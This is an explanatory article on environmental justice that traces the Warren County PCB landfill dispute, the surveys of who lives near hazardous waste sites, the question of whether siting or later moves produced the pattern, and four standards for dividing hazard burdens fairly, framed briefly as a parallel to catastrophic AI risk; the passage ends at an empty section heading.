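# Environmental justice, the fair siting of hazardous facilities, and catastrophic AI risk

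## What is environmental justice and how did it begin?

Environmental justice is the demand that people share environmental burdens and benefits fairly, along with the power to decide on them. The term also refers to the movement that makes this demand and the research field that developed alongside it. Both took shape in the United States around the complaint that people who live next to a landfill or a chemical plant bear its risks, while most of those who benefit from it live elsewhere. Critics now make the same complaint about artificial intelligence. Its developers and users collect the gains, but if the technology causes a catastrophe, the harm could reach people who gained little or nothing from it. The risk of such a catastrophe isn't tied to a particular site or the people living near it, so it is unclear which standards from the landfill disputes, if any, apply.

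The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has defined environmental justice as the "fair treatment and meaningful involvement" of all people, whatever their race, colour, national origin or income, in making and enforcing environmental law. Fair treatment is about who ends up with the pollution, and meaningful involvement is about who gets a say. Planners use the term locally unwanted land use (LULU) for a facility that serves many people but burdens those who live near it, such as a landfill or an incinerator. A hazardous waste facility, or TSDF, is a narrower legal category that covers any land or structure used for treating, storing or disposing of hazardous waste. The best-known early survey, the United Church of Christ's *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987), counted a facility as "commercial" if it took in other people's waste for a fee. Most of the famous figures cover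 only commercial facilities, so they leave out factories that bury their own waste on their own land.

### Warren County, 1978 to 2004

Most histories of the movement start in Warren County, a rural county in northeastern North Carolina. The dispute there was over polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), toxic industrial compounds common in the oil of electrical transformers. Congress singled out PCBs in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, and EPA rules required owners to destroy them or store them in approved landfills. In the summer of 1978, to save the cost of disposal, Robert Ward, who ran a transformer company in Raleigh, and a contractor named Robert Burns got rid of contaminated oil by spraying it along rural roads. Ward's employees fitted a tanker truck with a nozzle, and Burns and his sons drove it. According to UNC Libraries, at the University of North Carolina, they sprayed 240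 miles of roadside. A court convicted Ward in 1981.

North Carolina now had to dispose of some 60,000 tons of contaminated soil. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, later described the state's decision in *Siting of Hazardous Waste Landfills* (1983). Officials considered burning the soil, treating it along the roads, trucking it to an existing landfill in Alabama, or building a landfill in North Carolina. The EPA had not approved burning or roadside treatment, and the state judged the haul to Alabama too expensive, so a new landfill was the only option left.

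Officials evaluated more than 90 locations for the landfill. Beyond the federal rules on soil, slope and groundwater, they wanted at least 16 acres with road access, inside the ring of counties where the spills had occurred and away from dense population. Eleven sites looked promising, but detailed subsurface investigation ruled out nine. The last two, in Chatham County and Warren County, were essentially equal. The Chatham site was public land. The county refused to sell it after residents pressed the commissioners, and the state had no power to take it. The Warren site was a farm near the small community of Afton. McGurty (1997) recounts in *From NIMBY to Civil Rights* that the farmer, who was facing foreclosure and bankruptcy, sold it.

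That sequence could have ended the same way even if nobody in it had thought about race. The technical screening left two sites tied, and the tie was settled by the fact that only one owner could afford to refuse. Warren had also suffered the worst contamination of any county, so it was not strange to consider a site there. Sources disagree about how good the site was. The state's environmental impact statement says it met the federal requirements for PCB landfills, while the Exchange Project's *Warren County*, a University of North Carolina summary of the case, says it did not meet EPA guidelines. Both may be right, since the state had asked the EPA to waive three requirements, including the one on distance from groundwater.

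Residents had little formal say. Federal law let the public take part in permitting most hazardous waste landfills, but not in approving PCB disposal. Governor James Hunt announced the plan in December 1978, and in January 1979 the state voluntarily held a hearing to explain the choice it had already made. Opponents formed a citizens' group and brought two lawsuits, which failed but delayed construction for three years. In July 1982, days after building began, the local chapter of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People asked a federal court to stop the landfill, arguing that it was racial discrimination. According to GAO's summary, the court refused because nobody had suggested in any of the earlier hearings or suits that race motivated the choice, and because the state had picked Warren County mainly for the site's availability.

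The court was probably right about the earlier hearings. The first opponents were mostly white, and they argued about health, water and the local economy, as threatened neighbours usually do. McGurty's dissertation, *The construction of environmental justice*, traces how the argument moved from "not in my backyard" to "environmental racism". After the lawsuits failed, the opponents turned to direct action, for which they needed experienced civil rights organisers, and the argument changed within that alliance. She identifies the fear of losing local control over land as the idea that united white landowners and Black civil rights activists, who could both say that the state had overruled them.

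When the trucks came in 1982, protesters lay down in the road. Police made more than 500 arrests over about seven weeks, but the state still buried more than 7,000 truckloads of the soil. Very little was known then about the long-term effects of PCBs, and that uncertainty led people to protest. Luther Brown, a local pastor, remembered above all the "fear of the water being poisoned" (UNC Libraries, *The Fight for Survival and the Power of Faith*).

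Benjamin Chavis of the United Church of Christ was among those arrested. It is doubtful that he coined "environmental racism" in the Warren County jail, though he often gets the credit. *Spirit of Black Lake*, a history of earlier coalitions around jobs and civil rights, traces social movements' first use of both "environmental racism" and "environmental justice" to those coalitions, and argues that most accounts begin too late, in 1982. Rather than the vocabulary, Warren County supplied the mass arrests and a case simple enough to retell.

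Hunt had promised to detoxify the landfill once the technology existed. In 1993 residents learned that nearly a million gallons of water had collected inside and threatened the liner, and they negotiated with the state to form a joint committee to deal with it. Because the buried waste had contaminated soil around it, contractors had to treat 81,600 tons of soil, which they finished doing in October 2003. The work ended in 2004 at a cost of about $17 million, after residents had spent more than twenty years holding the state to its promise.

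### Counting who lives near the waste

The systematic counting of waste sites began in Houston, before the arrests. In 1979 the lawyer Linda McKeever Bullard sued to keep a landfill out of Northwood Manor, a middle-class, suburban and mostly Black neighbourhood. The case, Bean v. Southwestern Waste Management Corp., was the first to use civil rights law against the siting of a waste facility. She needed data, so her husband, the sociologist Robert Bullard, set out to map every landfill, incinerator and solid waste site that Houston had used since the 1920s. The Los Angeles Times reported in *The Eco-War Hits the Streets of the Inner City* (1991) that he did this by hand, with pins on colour-coded maps of census tracts.

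All five of Houston's city-owned landfills were in mostly Black neighbourhoods, as were six of the city's eight incinerators and three of the four private landfills. Black residents made up about 25 percent of the population then, and Bullard told The Revelator that 82 percent of the waste dumped in Houston went into Black neighbourhoods. Houston has no zoning, so he could not attribute the pattern to an old zoning map; individual officials had picked each site. The court still ruled against the residents, and the landfill opened. Bullard (1983) published the results in *Solid Waste Sites and the Black Houston Community*.

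If each of the thirteen city facilities had an independent one-in-four chance of being in a Black neighbourhood, the actual count of eleven or a higher one would occur about once in 90,000 tries. This calculation overstates how unlikely the result was, because a city that has put a dump somewhere has reasons to put the incinerator nearby, and because a quarter of the population need not mean a quarter of the neighbourhoods. Even so, chance is not a serious explanation. Bullard gathered the data for one side of a lawsuit, which is a reason for care, but the other side could easily check the location of a city landfill. The study's main limits are that it covers one city, and mostly household rubbish rather than hazardous waste.

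Two members of Congress then asked GAO to look at hazardous waste in particular. One of them, Walter Fauntroy, had been among those arrested in Warren County. The auditors identified all four offsite hazardous waste landfills (those not attached to a factory) in the eight southeastern states of EPA Region IV. They then had the Census Bureau look up who lived around each one in 1980.

| Landfill | People in the host census area | Black share: host area | Black share: county | Black share: state | Host area below the poverty level |
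|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Waste Management, Alabama | 626 | 90% | 69% | 26% | 42% |
| SCA Services, South Carolina | 849 | 38% | 44% | 30% | 31% |
| Industrial Chemical Company, South Carolina | 728 | 52% | 39% | 30% | 26% |
| Warren County PCB landfill, North Carolina | 804 | 66% | 60% | 22% | 32% |

The table supports the usual summary, "three out of four", but it covers only four landfills, and the host areas are tiny. The SCA Services result also depends on where the boundary is drawn. The landfill's own area was 38 percent Black, while the three neighbouring areas within about four miles were 92, 74 and 69 percent Black. The auditors made clear that they had not determined why anyone chose these sites, who lived there when the landfills opened, how the areas compared with others in the same state, or whether the landfills posed any risk.

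In 1986, Chavis's commission, part of the church that had joined the Warren County protest, hired a research firm to do a national study, and it published the results in 1987. The main analysis used 1980 census data to compare ZIP codes (postal areas) with and without a commercial hazardous waste facility. On average, minorities made up 12 percent of residents in ZIP codes with no facility, 24 percent in those with one, and 38 percent in those with two or more or with one of the country's five largest landfills.

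The survey became famous for finding that race was more closely associated with the location of facilities than any other variable the researchers tested, including household income and home values, even after they controlled for region and urbanisation. Neighbourhoods with facilities also had lower incomes and much cheaper homes than the counties around them, but poverty did not account for the racial gap. The United Church of Christ put the odds of the racial pattern arising by chance at less than 1 in 10,000, and concluded that race "has been a factor" in where the facilities went.

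That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because a tiny probability rules out luck but does not establish which of the remaining explanations is true. One critic noted in 1992 that whites outnumbered minorities in 21 of 27 areas with commercial hazardous waste landfills. This weakens the survey's findings less than it might seem, because in a mostly white country a community can have double the usual share of minority residents and still be mostly white. The survey's second part, on closed and abandoned toxic sites, is weaker because although three in five Black and Hispanic Americans lived in a community with at least one such site, so did more than half of all Americans.

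The survey influenced federal policy. Among other things, the commission urged the president to require federal agencies to consider how their policies affect racial and ethnic communities. Bill Clinton did so in 1994 with Executive Order 12898.

The church commissioned a new count for the twentieth anniversary. In *Toxic Wastes and Race at Twenty*, Bullard, Mohai and colleagues (2007) mapped the precise locations of 413 commercial facilities and used the 2000 census to estimate who lived within a 3-kilometre circle around each. Where a circle covered part of a census tract, they counted the same fraction of the tract's population. (The older approach used only the tract or ZIP code where a facility stood, and researchers dispute how much this choice affects the results.) About 9.2 million people lived within the circles. People of colour made up 56 percent of them, compared with 30 percent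 of people elsewhere, and the poverty rate was 18 percent inside the circles and 12 percent elsewhere. Where facilities were clustered, the share of people of colour rose to 69 percent.

Those percentages are much higher than the ones from 1987, but they do not show that things got worse, because both the country's population and the method had changed. In both surveys, the share near facilities is roughly double the share elsewhere. The way the figure falls with distance is more persuasive to a sceptic, because a quirk of one boundary would not produce that pattern. Using the 1990 census, Bullard and colleagues found that people of colour made up 47.7 percent of residents within one kilometre of a facility, 46.1 percent between one and three kilometres, 35.7 percent between three and five, and 22.2 percent beyond that.

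Together, the two national surveys provide strong evidence of a correlation between race and living near commercial hazardous waste facilities. Around 1980 and again around 2000, people of colour in the United States were much more likely than others to live near one, and differences in income did not account for this. The evidence does not support extending this finding to every unwanted facility. GAO's *Hazardous and Nonhazardous Waste*, a follow-up from 1995, sampled ordinary municipal landfills across the country and compared the people living within a mile of each with the rest of its county. The share of minorities or poor people was higher nearby at fewer than half of the landfills, so Houston's household landfills do not seem to have been typical.

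A correlation at one date also doesn't show how it arose. Companies may have built hazardous facilities where poor and minority families already lived, or such families may have moved in afterwards because the houses were cheap. The University of Michigan's *Minority, low-income neighborhoods targeted for hazardous waste* describes most of the earlier research as snapshots that could not distinguish between these explanations.

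The surveys measure how close people live to waste facilities, not whether the waste harmed them. Distance is sometimes a poor proxy for exposure, because a well-sealed landfill may release almost nothing to the people beside it, while a leaking one may contaminate a well some way off. When GAO reviewed the field in *10 Studies on Demographics Near Waste Facilities*, it found no study that had examined how much harmful material residents were exposed to. Showing that the waste made these communities sicker therefore requires other evidence.

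In October 1991 the same church commission brought hundreds of people of colour, most of them organisers from affected communities, to Washington for the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit. In her foreword to Bullard and colleagues, Linda Jaramillo, who later led the church's justice ministries, dated the movement's birth to this meeting rather than to the arrests nine years earlier. The delegates adopted seventeen Principles of Environmental Justice, which went beyond unequal siting. They claimed a right to take part as equal partners at every level of decision-making, including the early assessment of whether a facility is needed at all, and they asked for full compensation for those already harmed. They also demanded an end to the production of toxins, regardless of where it took place.

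## Which came first, the facilities or the people?

Researchers call it disparate siting when facilities go disproportionately to places where poor or minority people already live, and post-siting demographic change when the population changes after a facility opens. Either process, or both, could have produced the correlation in the national surveys. Telling them apart requires knowing who lived around a site when the facility opened and how that population was changing before and afterwards. Few researchers have managed this, because opening dates are hard to establish and census boundaries change between decades.

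### How each process would work

Companies have commercial reasons to site facilities near poor people. They want cheap land, good transport and nearby workers, and poorer households also live where land is cheap. The review *Which came first, people or pollution?* (Mohai and Saha, 2015) sets this market explanation beside a political one, in which firms take the "path of least resistance". Protest delays projects and brings bad publicity, so firms will prefer communities that lack the money and connections to fight.

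In 1984 the consultants Cerrell Associates put advice of this kind in writing, in a report for the California Waste Management Board. It described the communities least likely to protest against a waste site as poor, Catholic, without a college education and "not involved in voluntary associations". The economists Banzhaf, Ma and Timmins (2018) discuss the report in their review *Environmental Justice*, alongside the case of Kettleman City, a Californian town where 90 percent of residents were Hispanic and 40 percent spoke no English. A waste company proposed a toxic waste incinerator there in 1988. Residents got inadequate notice, translators were provided grudgingly, and public meetings were held in places that were hard to reach. Kings County expected $7 million a year from the incinerator, to be spread over its 1,400 square miles, and initially approved it. One report and one town can't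 establish how common this was, but Banzhaf and colleagues also cite research from the 1990s by Hamilton, who found that firms were more likely to expand their hazardous waste processing in communities where fewer people voted.

Racial discrimination can involve open hostility, or a firm using race to predict who will be unable to resist. It can also happen without any present intent. In the early and middle twentieth century, cities zoned land in and beside minority neighbourhoods for industry, while restrictive covenants and lenders kept minority families from buying elsewhere. A firm that now picks an industrial zone without considering race still ends up next to those families. Mohai and Saha call this by an older term, "side-effect" discrimination.

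After a facility opens, any further change in who lives nearby happens through the housing market. Smells, noise and fear for health push down rents and house prices, and households then choose where to live based on what they can afford. Suppose that a year's rent is $12,000 in a clean neighbourhood and $9,000 beside a landfill, and that every household would give up as much as a tenth of the money it has left after rent to live in the clean one. A family with an income of $90,000 would have $81,000 left beside the landfill and $78,000 in the clean neighbourhood, a loss of about 4 percent, so it chooses the clean neighbourhood. A family with $30,000 would go from $21,000 to $18,000, a loss of 14 percent, so it lives beside the landfill, even though it dislikes the landfill as much as the richer family does. If one racial group is poorer than another across the whole range of incomes, a larger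 share of its members will therefore live beside landfills, even if no landlord or seller discriminates.

Where landlords and sellers discriminate, income alone does not determine who can leave a polluted area. Estate agents have "steered" minority buyers towards minority neighbourhoods, and lenders have refused them mortgages in white ones. A Black family with enough money to move may therefore have fewer places to go than a white family with the same income.

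### Where to draw the neighbourhood

In 1994 Anderton and colleagues published a national study that contradicted the United Church of Christ's survey. According to Banzhaf and colleagues, race was not significantly correlated with the location of waste facilities once the researchers controlled for socio-economic conditions. The host areas stood out most for manufacturing employment, which suggested that facilities had gone where the industrial workers were.

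They mainly compared census tracts that contained a facility with tracts that did not, a method called unit-hazard coincidence. A tract usually holds a few thousand people, so it is small in a city and large in a desert. In a companion study with the same title as their review, Mohai and Saha report that tracts containing a commercial hazardous waste facility ranged from 0.07 square miles to 7,521, an area larger than Connecticut. The facilities also tended to be near the edges of their tracts, with about 71 percent within half a mile of a boundary and 49 percent within a quarter of a mile. The method can therefore count a family fifty miles from a facility as living near it and put a family across the road in the unaffected comparison group.

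Distance-based methods draw a circle around the facility instead. Bullard and colleagues used one called areal apportionment, which counts a tract's residents in proportion to the share of the tract's area inside the circle. In an invented example, a facility stands near the edge of tract A, which is large and mostly white. A circle with a 3-kilometre radius around the facility covers about 28 square kilometres.

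| Tract | Area | Part inside the circle | Residents | Minority residents | Residents counted | Minority residents counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (contains the facility) | 100 km² | 20% | 4,000 | 400 | 800 | 80 |
| B | 4 km² | 100% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| C | 8 km² | 50% | 6,000 | 3,600 | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| Total in the circle | | | | | 8,800 | 5,880 |

By this count, 67 percent of the people near the facility belong to minorities. Unit-hazard coincidence would count only tract A, giving 10 percent. It would also place B and C among the areas without a facility, raising the minority share in those areas. A cruder distance method, 50 percent areal containment, includes all of any tract that has at least half its area inside the circle. Here it would include B and C but not A, giving 69 percent.

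Areal apportionment assumes that people are spread evenly across each tract. If everyone in tract A lived in a village next to the facility, the true figure would be 52 percent. The example's result would also reverse if the facility stood in a minority tract surrounded by white tracts. Which error dominates in practice is an empirical question. Mohai and Saha found in earlier work that tracts close to a facility but not containing one looked more like the host tracts than like tracts farther away, which means the older method had been putting affected people into the control group.

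Banzhaf and colleagues got a similar result with a different hazard. They compared 2000 emissions from the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register of large industrial polluters, with who lived nearby. Emissions rose with the Black and Hispanic shares of the population when they counted facilities within 3 kilometres of a tract's centre, but the relationship was negative or not statistically significant when they counted only facilities inside the tract. They prefer the distance measure, but note that tracts can exaggerate a disparity as well as hide one. Because the census groups similar people together, a small cluster beside a facility can represent a much wider area.

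### Following neighbourhoods over time

In *Locally Undesirable Land Uses in Minority Neighborhoods*, Been (1994) revisited two of the early studies to find out who lived near each site when it opened. Been found that the areas around the four landfills in the GAO study had been disproportionately Black from the start, so later changes in the housing market could not explain the pattern there. In Houston, both siting and later market changes seemed to have contributed.

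The first national studies to follow neighbourhoods over time found little sign that facilities were disproportionately placed in minority or poor neighbourhoods, or that minority or poor residents moved in afterwards. Oakes, Anderton and Anderson (1996) compared host tracts with other industrial tracts across the 1970, 1980 and 1990 censuses and concluded that companies had not systematically put facilities in minority or poor communities. Been and Gupta (1997), in *Coming to the Nuisance or Going to the Barrios*, found that the Black share of a tract at the start of a decade did not affect its chance of receiving a facility during that decade. The Hispanic share made a difference in 1970 but not later, and poorer tracts were less likely to receive one. Both studies relied on unit-hazard coincidence. Any disparity must come from one of the two processes, so finding neither nearly amounts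 to denying that the disparity exists, and Oakes and colleagues did report no significant racial difference between host and other tracts in 1990.

Pastor, Sadd and Hipp (2001) studied areas within a quarter of a mile and within one mile of hazardous waste facilities in and around Los Angeles. Places that later received a facility already had more minority residents than other places, and race predicted the location better than income or other socio-economic measures. Minority residents did not move in disproportionately afterwards. Facilities also tended to go where one minority group was replacing another, which the researchers called "ethnic churning", even if the total minority share was steady. Neighbours who have only just met are probably slower to organise, which may explain this pattern.

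The national and local studies differed in both method and area covered, so it was unclear which difference mattered. In their companion study, Mohai and Saha applied both methods to the same facilities nationwide. They started with 413 that were operating in 1999, dropped those that opened before 1966 because the opening dates were unreliable, and sorted the remaining 319 into six groups by opening date. For each group, they used the census nearest to the opening and compared people within 3 kilometres with people farther away. The white share was lower near the facilities at the time of siting in all six groups. The gap nearly vanished when they used unit-hazard coincidence, and for some groups it reversed. Since the facilities and years were the same, the choice of method must account for most of the conflict among the national studies. It doesn't account for every result. Shaikh and Loomis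 compared whole ZIP codes in Denver in 1999 and did find disparate siting, although race mostly lost its significance after they controlled for socio-economic conditions.

The racial gap around the facilities also widened after they opened. But earlier censuses show that around facilities that opened from 1976 onwards, white residents had already been leaving, and Hispanic and Asian residents arriving, for a decade or two. Mohai and Saha infer that the facilities were placed in neighbourhoods that were already changing and did not cause the change. The number of Black residents hardly changed in most periods, before or after the facilities opened.

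This is good evidence against the claim that each new facility drove residents away, but weaker evidence against sorting in general. Many of these places may already have had factories and freight yards. If white families had been leaving because of that older pollution, the new hazardous waste permit would have come after the sorting had begun. Births may also explain part of the growth in minority populations. Hispanic birth rates in 2000 were nearly double those of non-Hispanic whites, and Mohai and Saha had no birth records for individual tracts.

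They then used logistic regression to test whether race predicted siting after controlling for property values, education and occupation. This method estimates how each characteristic of a tract changes the odds that it lay near a new facility.

| Facility opened | Facilities | Groups whose larger share predicted a facility, after controls | Did lower property values predict one? |
|---|---|---|---|
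| 1966–1970 | 26 | Hispanic | No |
| 1971–1975 | 55 | None | No |
| 1976–1980 | 88 | Black, Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander | No |
| 1981–1985 | 68 | Black, Hispanic | Yes |
| 1986–1990 | 58 | Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander | Yes |
| 1991–1995 | 24 | Asian and Pacific Islander | Yes |

Mohai and Saha conclude that race was an independent predictor in nearly all the periods, and their table supports this if a result for any minority group counts. For Black residents, whose neighbourhoods were at the centre of the movement's original complaint, it held in only two of the six periods. Those two periods cover 156 of the 319 facilities, however, and the effect was large. The coefficient on the Black share for 1981–1985 was 1.901. If shares are on a scale from 0 to 1, a tract that was 60 percent Black had about 2.6 times the odds of lying near a new facility as a tract that was 10 percent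 Black and otherwise alike (e^(1.901 × 0.5)). In the two periods before 1976, a larger Black share predicted *lower* odds after controls. The 60 percent Black tract had about half the odds of the 10 percent Black tract in 1966–1970 and about three-quarters in 1971–1975.

The timing fits the political explanation. Mohai and Saha had earlier found that siting disparities in Michigan appeared only in the 1970s and grew in the 1980s, when events such as the discovery of buried chemicals at Love Canal, in New York State, made Americans fear hazardous waste. Richer white communities learned to oppose new facilities, so the facilities went to other communities. Property values did not predict where facilities were sited before 1981, which weakens the theory that firms were only looking for cheap land.

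Three limitations weaken these results somewhat. The regressions don't control for how urban a tract is, and facilities in big cities would tend to have fewer white neighbours than the national average even if companies had chosen sites within those cities without regard to race. The Los Angeles study is less open to this objection because it makes comparisons only within one urban region. The regressions also treat every tract near a facility as a separate case, so a single site in a dense city can add a cluster of similar tracts and make the results look more certain than a sample of 319 facilities justifies. Finally, the data omit facilities that closed before 1999. If white neighbourhoods were better at getting facilities shut down as well as at keeping them out, the remaining facilities would make the original siting look more unequal than it was.

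Economists are also less sure that race works independently of markets. Banzhaf and colleagues accept that facilities went to areas with more minority residents, but they cite Wolverton (2009), who modelled how firms choose locations. She found that land, labour and transport explained the pattern better than neighbourhood demographics did. Her finding would not rule out a role for race, since past discrimination helped decide which neighbourhoods had cheap land and a railway line.

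### Why moves are hard to see

The evidence on how populations change after siting is mixed. *Superfund taint and neighborhood change* followed the populations around seven contaminated sites on the federal clean-up list from 1970 to 2000 and reported little evidence that any group was "coming to the nuisance". Ho (2019), in the preliminary draft *Living near Trash*, compared city blocks within a mile of a newly opened municipal waste site with blocks farther away, and found that the white population nearby fell by 11 percent. Both results could be right, because household rubbish may smell worse than hazardous waste but frighten people less.

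They could also both be poor guides, because neighbourhood averages can hide the moves that researchers are looking for. Imagine four households with incomes of $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000 in one district, and two with $50,000 and $60,000 in the next. A facility opens in the poorer district, and its richest household moves to the other one. Average income falls from $25,000 to $20,000 in the poorer district and from $55,000 to $50,000 in the richer one. Because both averages fall by $5,000, a researcher who compares the changes will find no difference, although the facility drove a household out. Banzhaf and colleagues describe this problem and add that reputations change slowly, so people may keep avoiding a site for years after its clean-up.

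Depro, Timmins and O'Neil (2015), in *White Flight and Coming to the Nuisance*, identify a further difficulty, which is that census totals do not show how many people moved in or out. If a district has 1,000 Hispanic residents in two successive censuses, perhaps nobody moved, or perhaps 300 left because of the pollution and 300 others came for the lower rents. Depro and colleagues added assumptions about how households weigh pollution against other goods and applied the model to toxic air pollution in Los Angeles County. They found that minority households were less inclined than white ones to move away from pollution, largely because of unequal incomes. This finding depends on the model's assumptions, but it does address the relevant question of how households move in response to pollution.

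Following individual people avoids much of this problem. In 2014, Pais and colleagues used a long-running survey of American families to track moves between 1991 and 2007. Among households that moved often, white households tended to end up in successively cleaner tracts and Black households in successively more polluted ones. Differences in socio-economic status did not explain the gap.

Housing discrimination may be one reason for the disparity. In *Housing Discrimination and the Toxics Exposure Gap in the United States*, Christensen, Sarmiento-Barbieri and Timmins (2022) sent enquiries to landlords on a major rental website, varying only the name of the supposed renter. All the homes were in housing markets with large sources of toxic air pollution. Renters with African American or Hispanic names were 41 percent less likely than renters with white names to get a reply about homes in less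 exposed locations. There was no such gap in the most exposed locations. Because the researchers assigned the names, differences in income or taste cannot explain the result. The experiment does not measure how much of the national disparity comes from landlords, and getting a reply is only the first step of a housing search, but it is the cleanest evidence that discrimination limits where people can live in a way that raises their exposure.

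Taken with the siting studies, this evidence makes it hard to believe that either siting or the housing market alone explains why minority households are more likely to live near pollution. The evidence for disparate siting is strongest for hazardous waste facilities that opened between 1976 and 1985. Housing markets then appear to have kept minority households near pollution, and sometimes moved them towards it, even where no particular facility caused a visible change in who lived nearby.

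### Does moving in count as consent?

When a facility arrives in a settled neighbourhood, the residents have not chosen it, and they can object to the decision itself. If they moved in afterwards because the rent was low, their complaint is less obvious. In *Environmental Racism Reconsidered*, Blais argues that advocates of environmental justice have never coherently explained why the distribution of such facilities is unfair, even if it is disproportionate. Banzhaf and colleagues explain that an economist might see a poor family beside a landfill as having put food or clothing ahead of clean air, and as knowing its own needs better than anyone else does. On this view, the injustice would lie in the distribution of income, and the landfill would be one of its many effects.

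It is true that forbidding the family to rent the cheap flat would not help it. But a choice can be sensible for the person who makes it without releasing everybody else from responsibility. For a low rent to count as consent to a risk, the tenant would have to know about the risk and have a real alternative, and both conditions often fail. In Tarrant County, Texas, Vissing and Timmins studied leases between homeowners and shale gas companies and found that Black owners were less likely than white owners of similar income to have clauses protecting them from health and environmental risks. Hispanic owners did as well as white ones, except in areas where few people spoke good English. These people had signed contracts, and some had still got worse terms, apparently for want of information. The rental experiment bears on the alternatives: a tenant who gets no reply about the cleaner flat has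 not turned it down. (A hazard that reached everyone would leave no cleaner flat to ask about.)

The consent argument is even weaker for children. Exposure before birth and in early childhood can damage their health and reduce their later earnings. A child may therefore be poor as an adult partly because of where their parents could afford to live, and then face the same choice of neighbourhoods.

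The order of events also affects which remedies can work. Fairer siting rules would have protected people who already lived near the sites companies chose. They would do much less where poorer people moved in afterward, because a facility moved to a richer district may lower rents there and attract poorer tenants. Resources' *Unpopular Neighbors* says that efforts to achieve a more equitable distribution would then have to "extend beyond changes in the siting process".

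Cleaning up a site can also fail its neighbours through the housing market. If the area becomes more attractive, owners gain from higher prices, while tenants pay more rent and may have to leave. How often this happens is uncertain. In *Moving Beyond Cleanup*, Banzhaf and McCormick found conflicting evidence on whether property prices rise after a clean-up, somewhat better evidence that incomes rise, and no evidence of an effect on racial composition. Protecting tenants during a clean-up, for example by keeping some homes affordable, is a better response to the risk of displacement than leaving the pollution in place. To the extent that landlords are turning minority applicants away from cleaner streets, enforcing housing laws against those landlords would reduce exposure without moving any facilities.

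## What makes a distribution of hazards unjust?

How minority households came to live near hazardous waste does not settle whether the result is unfair. Blais complained that nobody had coherently explained why it would be. Political theorists usually answer by separating three dimensions of justice. Distributive justice is fairness in who receives which burdens and benefits. Procedural justice is fairness in how people make decisions and who takes part. Recognition justice is equal respect for affected groups, their knowledge and their standing. Schlosberg (2004), in *Reconceiving Environmental Justice*, found all three in the demands of activists around the world and criticised other theorists for attending almost entirely to distribution. Schlosberg (2007), in *Defining Environmental Justice*, added capabilities, roughly what people are in a position to do with their lives.

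### Four standards for dividing a hazard

A "fair distribution" of hazards can mean at least four things: equal burdens, burdens in proportion to benefits, a minimum of safety for everyone, or priority to the worst off. People often fail to distinguish them.

In *Environmental Justice: Creating Equality, Reclaiming Democracy* (2002), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette presumes that equal treatment is defensible and that "only different or unequal treatment requires justification". Katie McShane's review of the book explains that merit, special need, compensation owed or society's interest in providing incentives can each justify unequal treatment. Under this presumption, whoever wants a hazard in a town has to give a reason, and the residents don't have to prove that anyone wronged them. But because the list of acceptable reasons is long, the presumption doesn't determine how much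 each town should bear.

The philosopher Peter Wenz defended the proportional standard in his essay *Just Garbage*. Manchester University course slides quote his principle as "Other things being equal, those who derive benefits should sustain commensurate burdens." He was answering the common excuse that minority neighbourhoods get the waste only because they are poor, and that nobody is to blame for a side effect they foresee but do not intend. According to a College of Charleston outline, Wenz seems to accept that unintended side effects can be blameless, but only if the practice that causes them is legitimate, and he thought that concentrating hazards among poor people was unjust whatever their race.

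Van Uffelen, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) summarise the theory behind the other two standards in *Towards an Environmental Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Harry Frankfurt, writing about money, held that what matters morally is that each person has enough, even if some have more. John Rawls accepted inequalities only if they make the least advantaged as well off as possible.

Suppose three equal-sized towns, Ashby, Burton and Carlow, share a region whose factories produce hazardous waste. Burning the waste creates 120 points of risk, which officials can divide among the towns however they like. One point is a one-in-a-million annual chance of death for each resident of a town. Ashby gets 60 percent of the factories' benefits, Burton 30 percent and Carlow 10 percent. Other pollution already exposes Ashby to 20 points, Burton to 40, and Carlow, the poorest town, to 100. The safety standard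 limits each town to 150 points from all sources. The table gives each town's risk from the waste, with its total risk in brackets.

| Division of the waste risk | Ashby | Burton | Carlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 (30) | 30 (70) | 80 (180) |
| Equal burdens | 40 (60) | 40 (80) | 40 (140) |
| In proportion to benefits | 72 (92) | 36 (76) | 12 (112) |
| Minimum of safety, by the smallest change | 10 (30) | 60 (100) | 50 (150) |
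| Priority to the worst off | 70 (90) | 50 (90) | 0 (100) |

Today's division fails all four standards, so confusing them often does no harm, but they require different remedies. Officials can meet the safety limit by moving 30 points from Carlow to Burton, while Ashby, which gains the most, keeps its 10. Equalizing burdens would give Ashby 30 more points, but Carlow would still be by far the most dangerous place to live.

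The proportional standard and priority to the worst off give similar results in the table only because the richest town also gains the most. Suppose the factories' jobs and taxes go mainly to Carlow, so that Carlow gets 60 percent of the benefits and Ashby 10. Under the proportional standard, Carlow now takes 72 points of waste risk, for a total of 172, which is over the limit. Under priority to the worst off, it still takes none. A company that offers jobs to a poor town is relying on the proportional standard. One reply is that jobs and goods aren't the only benefits. In *"Underburdened" Communities*, Bratspies argues that richer places get clean air, water and land by sending their waste elsewhere. If those benefits count, Ashby gains more than its share of the jobs and taxes.

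It also matters which hazards one equalises. The "equal burdens" row divides only the waste. If the aim were equal risk from all sources, each town would need about 93 points, but Carlow is at 100 before any waste arrives. The closest officials can get is 90 each for Ashby and Burton and 100 for Carlow. They could reach exact equality only by creating another 20 points of needless pollution to bring every town to 100, which would hurt Ashby and Burton without helping anyone in Carlow.

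Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. McShane raises it, though not under that name, against Shrader-Frechette's description of the movement as an attempt to equalise the burdens of pollution. She points out that making everyone suffer as much as those who now suffer most would also equalise the burdens, though she adds that Shrader-Frechette clearly doesn't want this. The objection shows that equality can't be the only standard. It barely weakens a presumption of equality, because there is good reason to treat towns unequally when the alternative is worse for some people and better for nobody.

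Perhaps no single standard is right for every case. Wenz (1988, cited in Schlosberg) argued for using principles from several theories without deriving them all from one. The geographer David Harvey objected that local groups with contradictory ideas of justice will not change anything unless they agree on a common one. A more practical worry is that people who may choose among four standards will choose the one that suits them. Ranking the standards in advance would help. For example, if officials apply the safety limit first and the proportional standard only to what remains, the promise of jobs can't push Carlow above 150.

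### What a fair hearing adds

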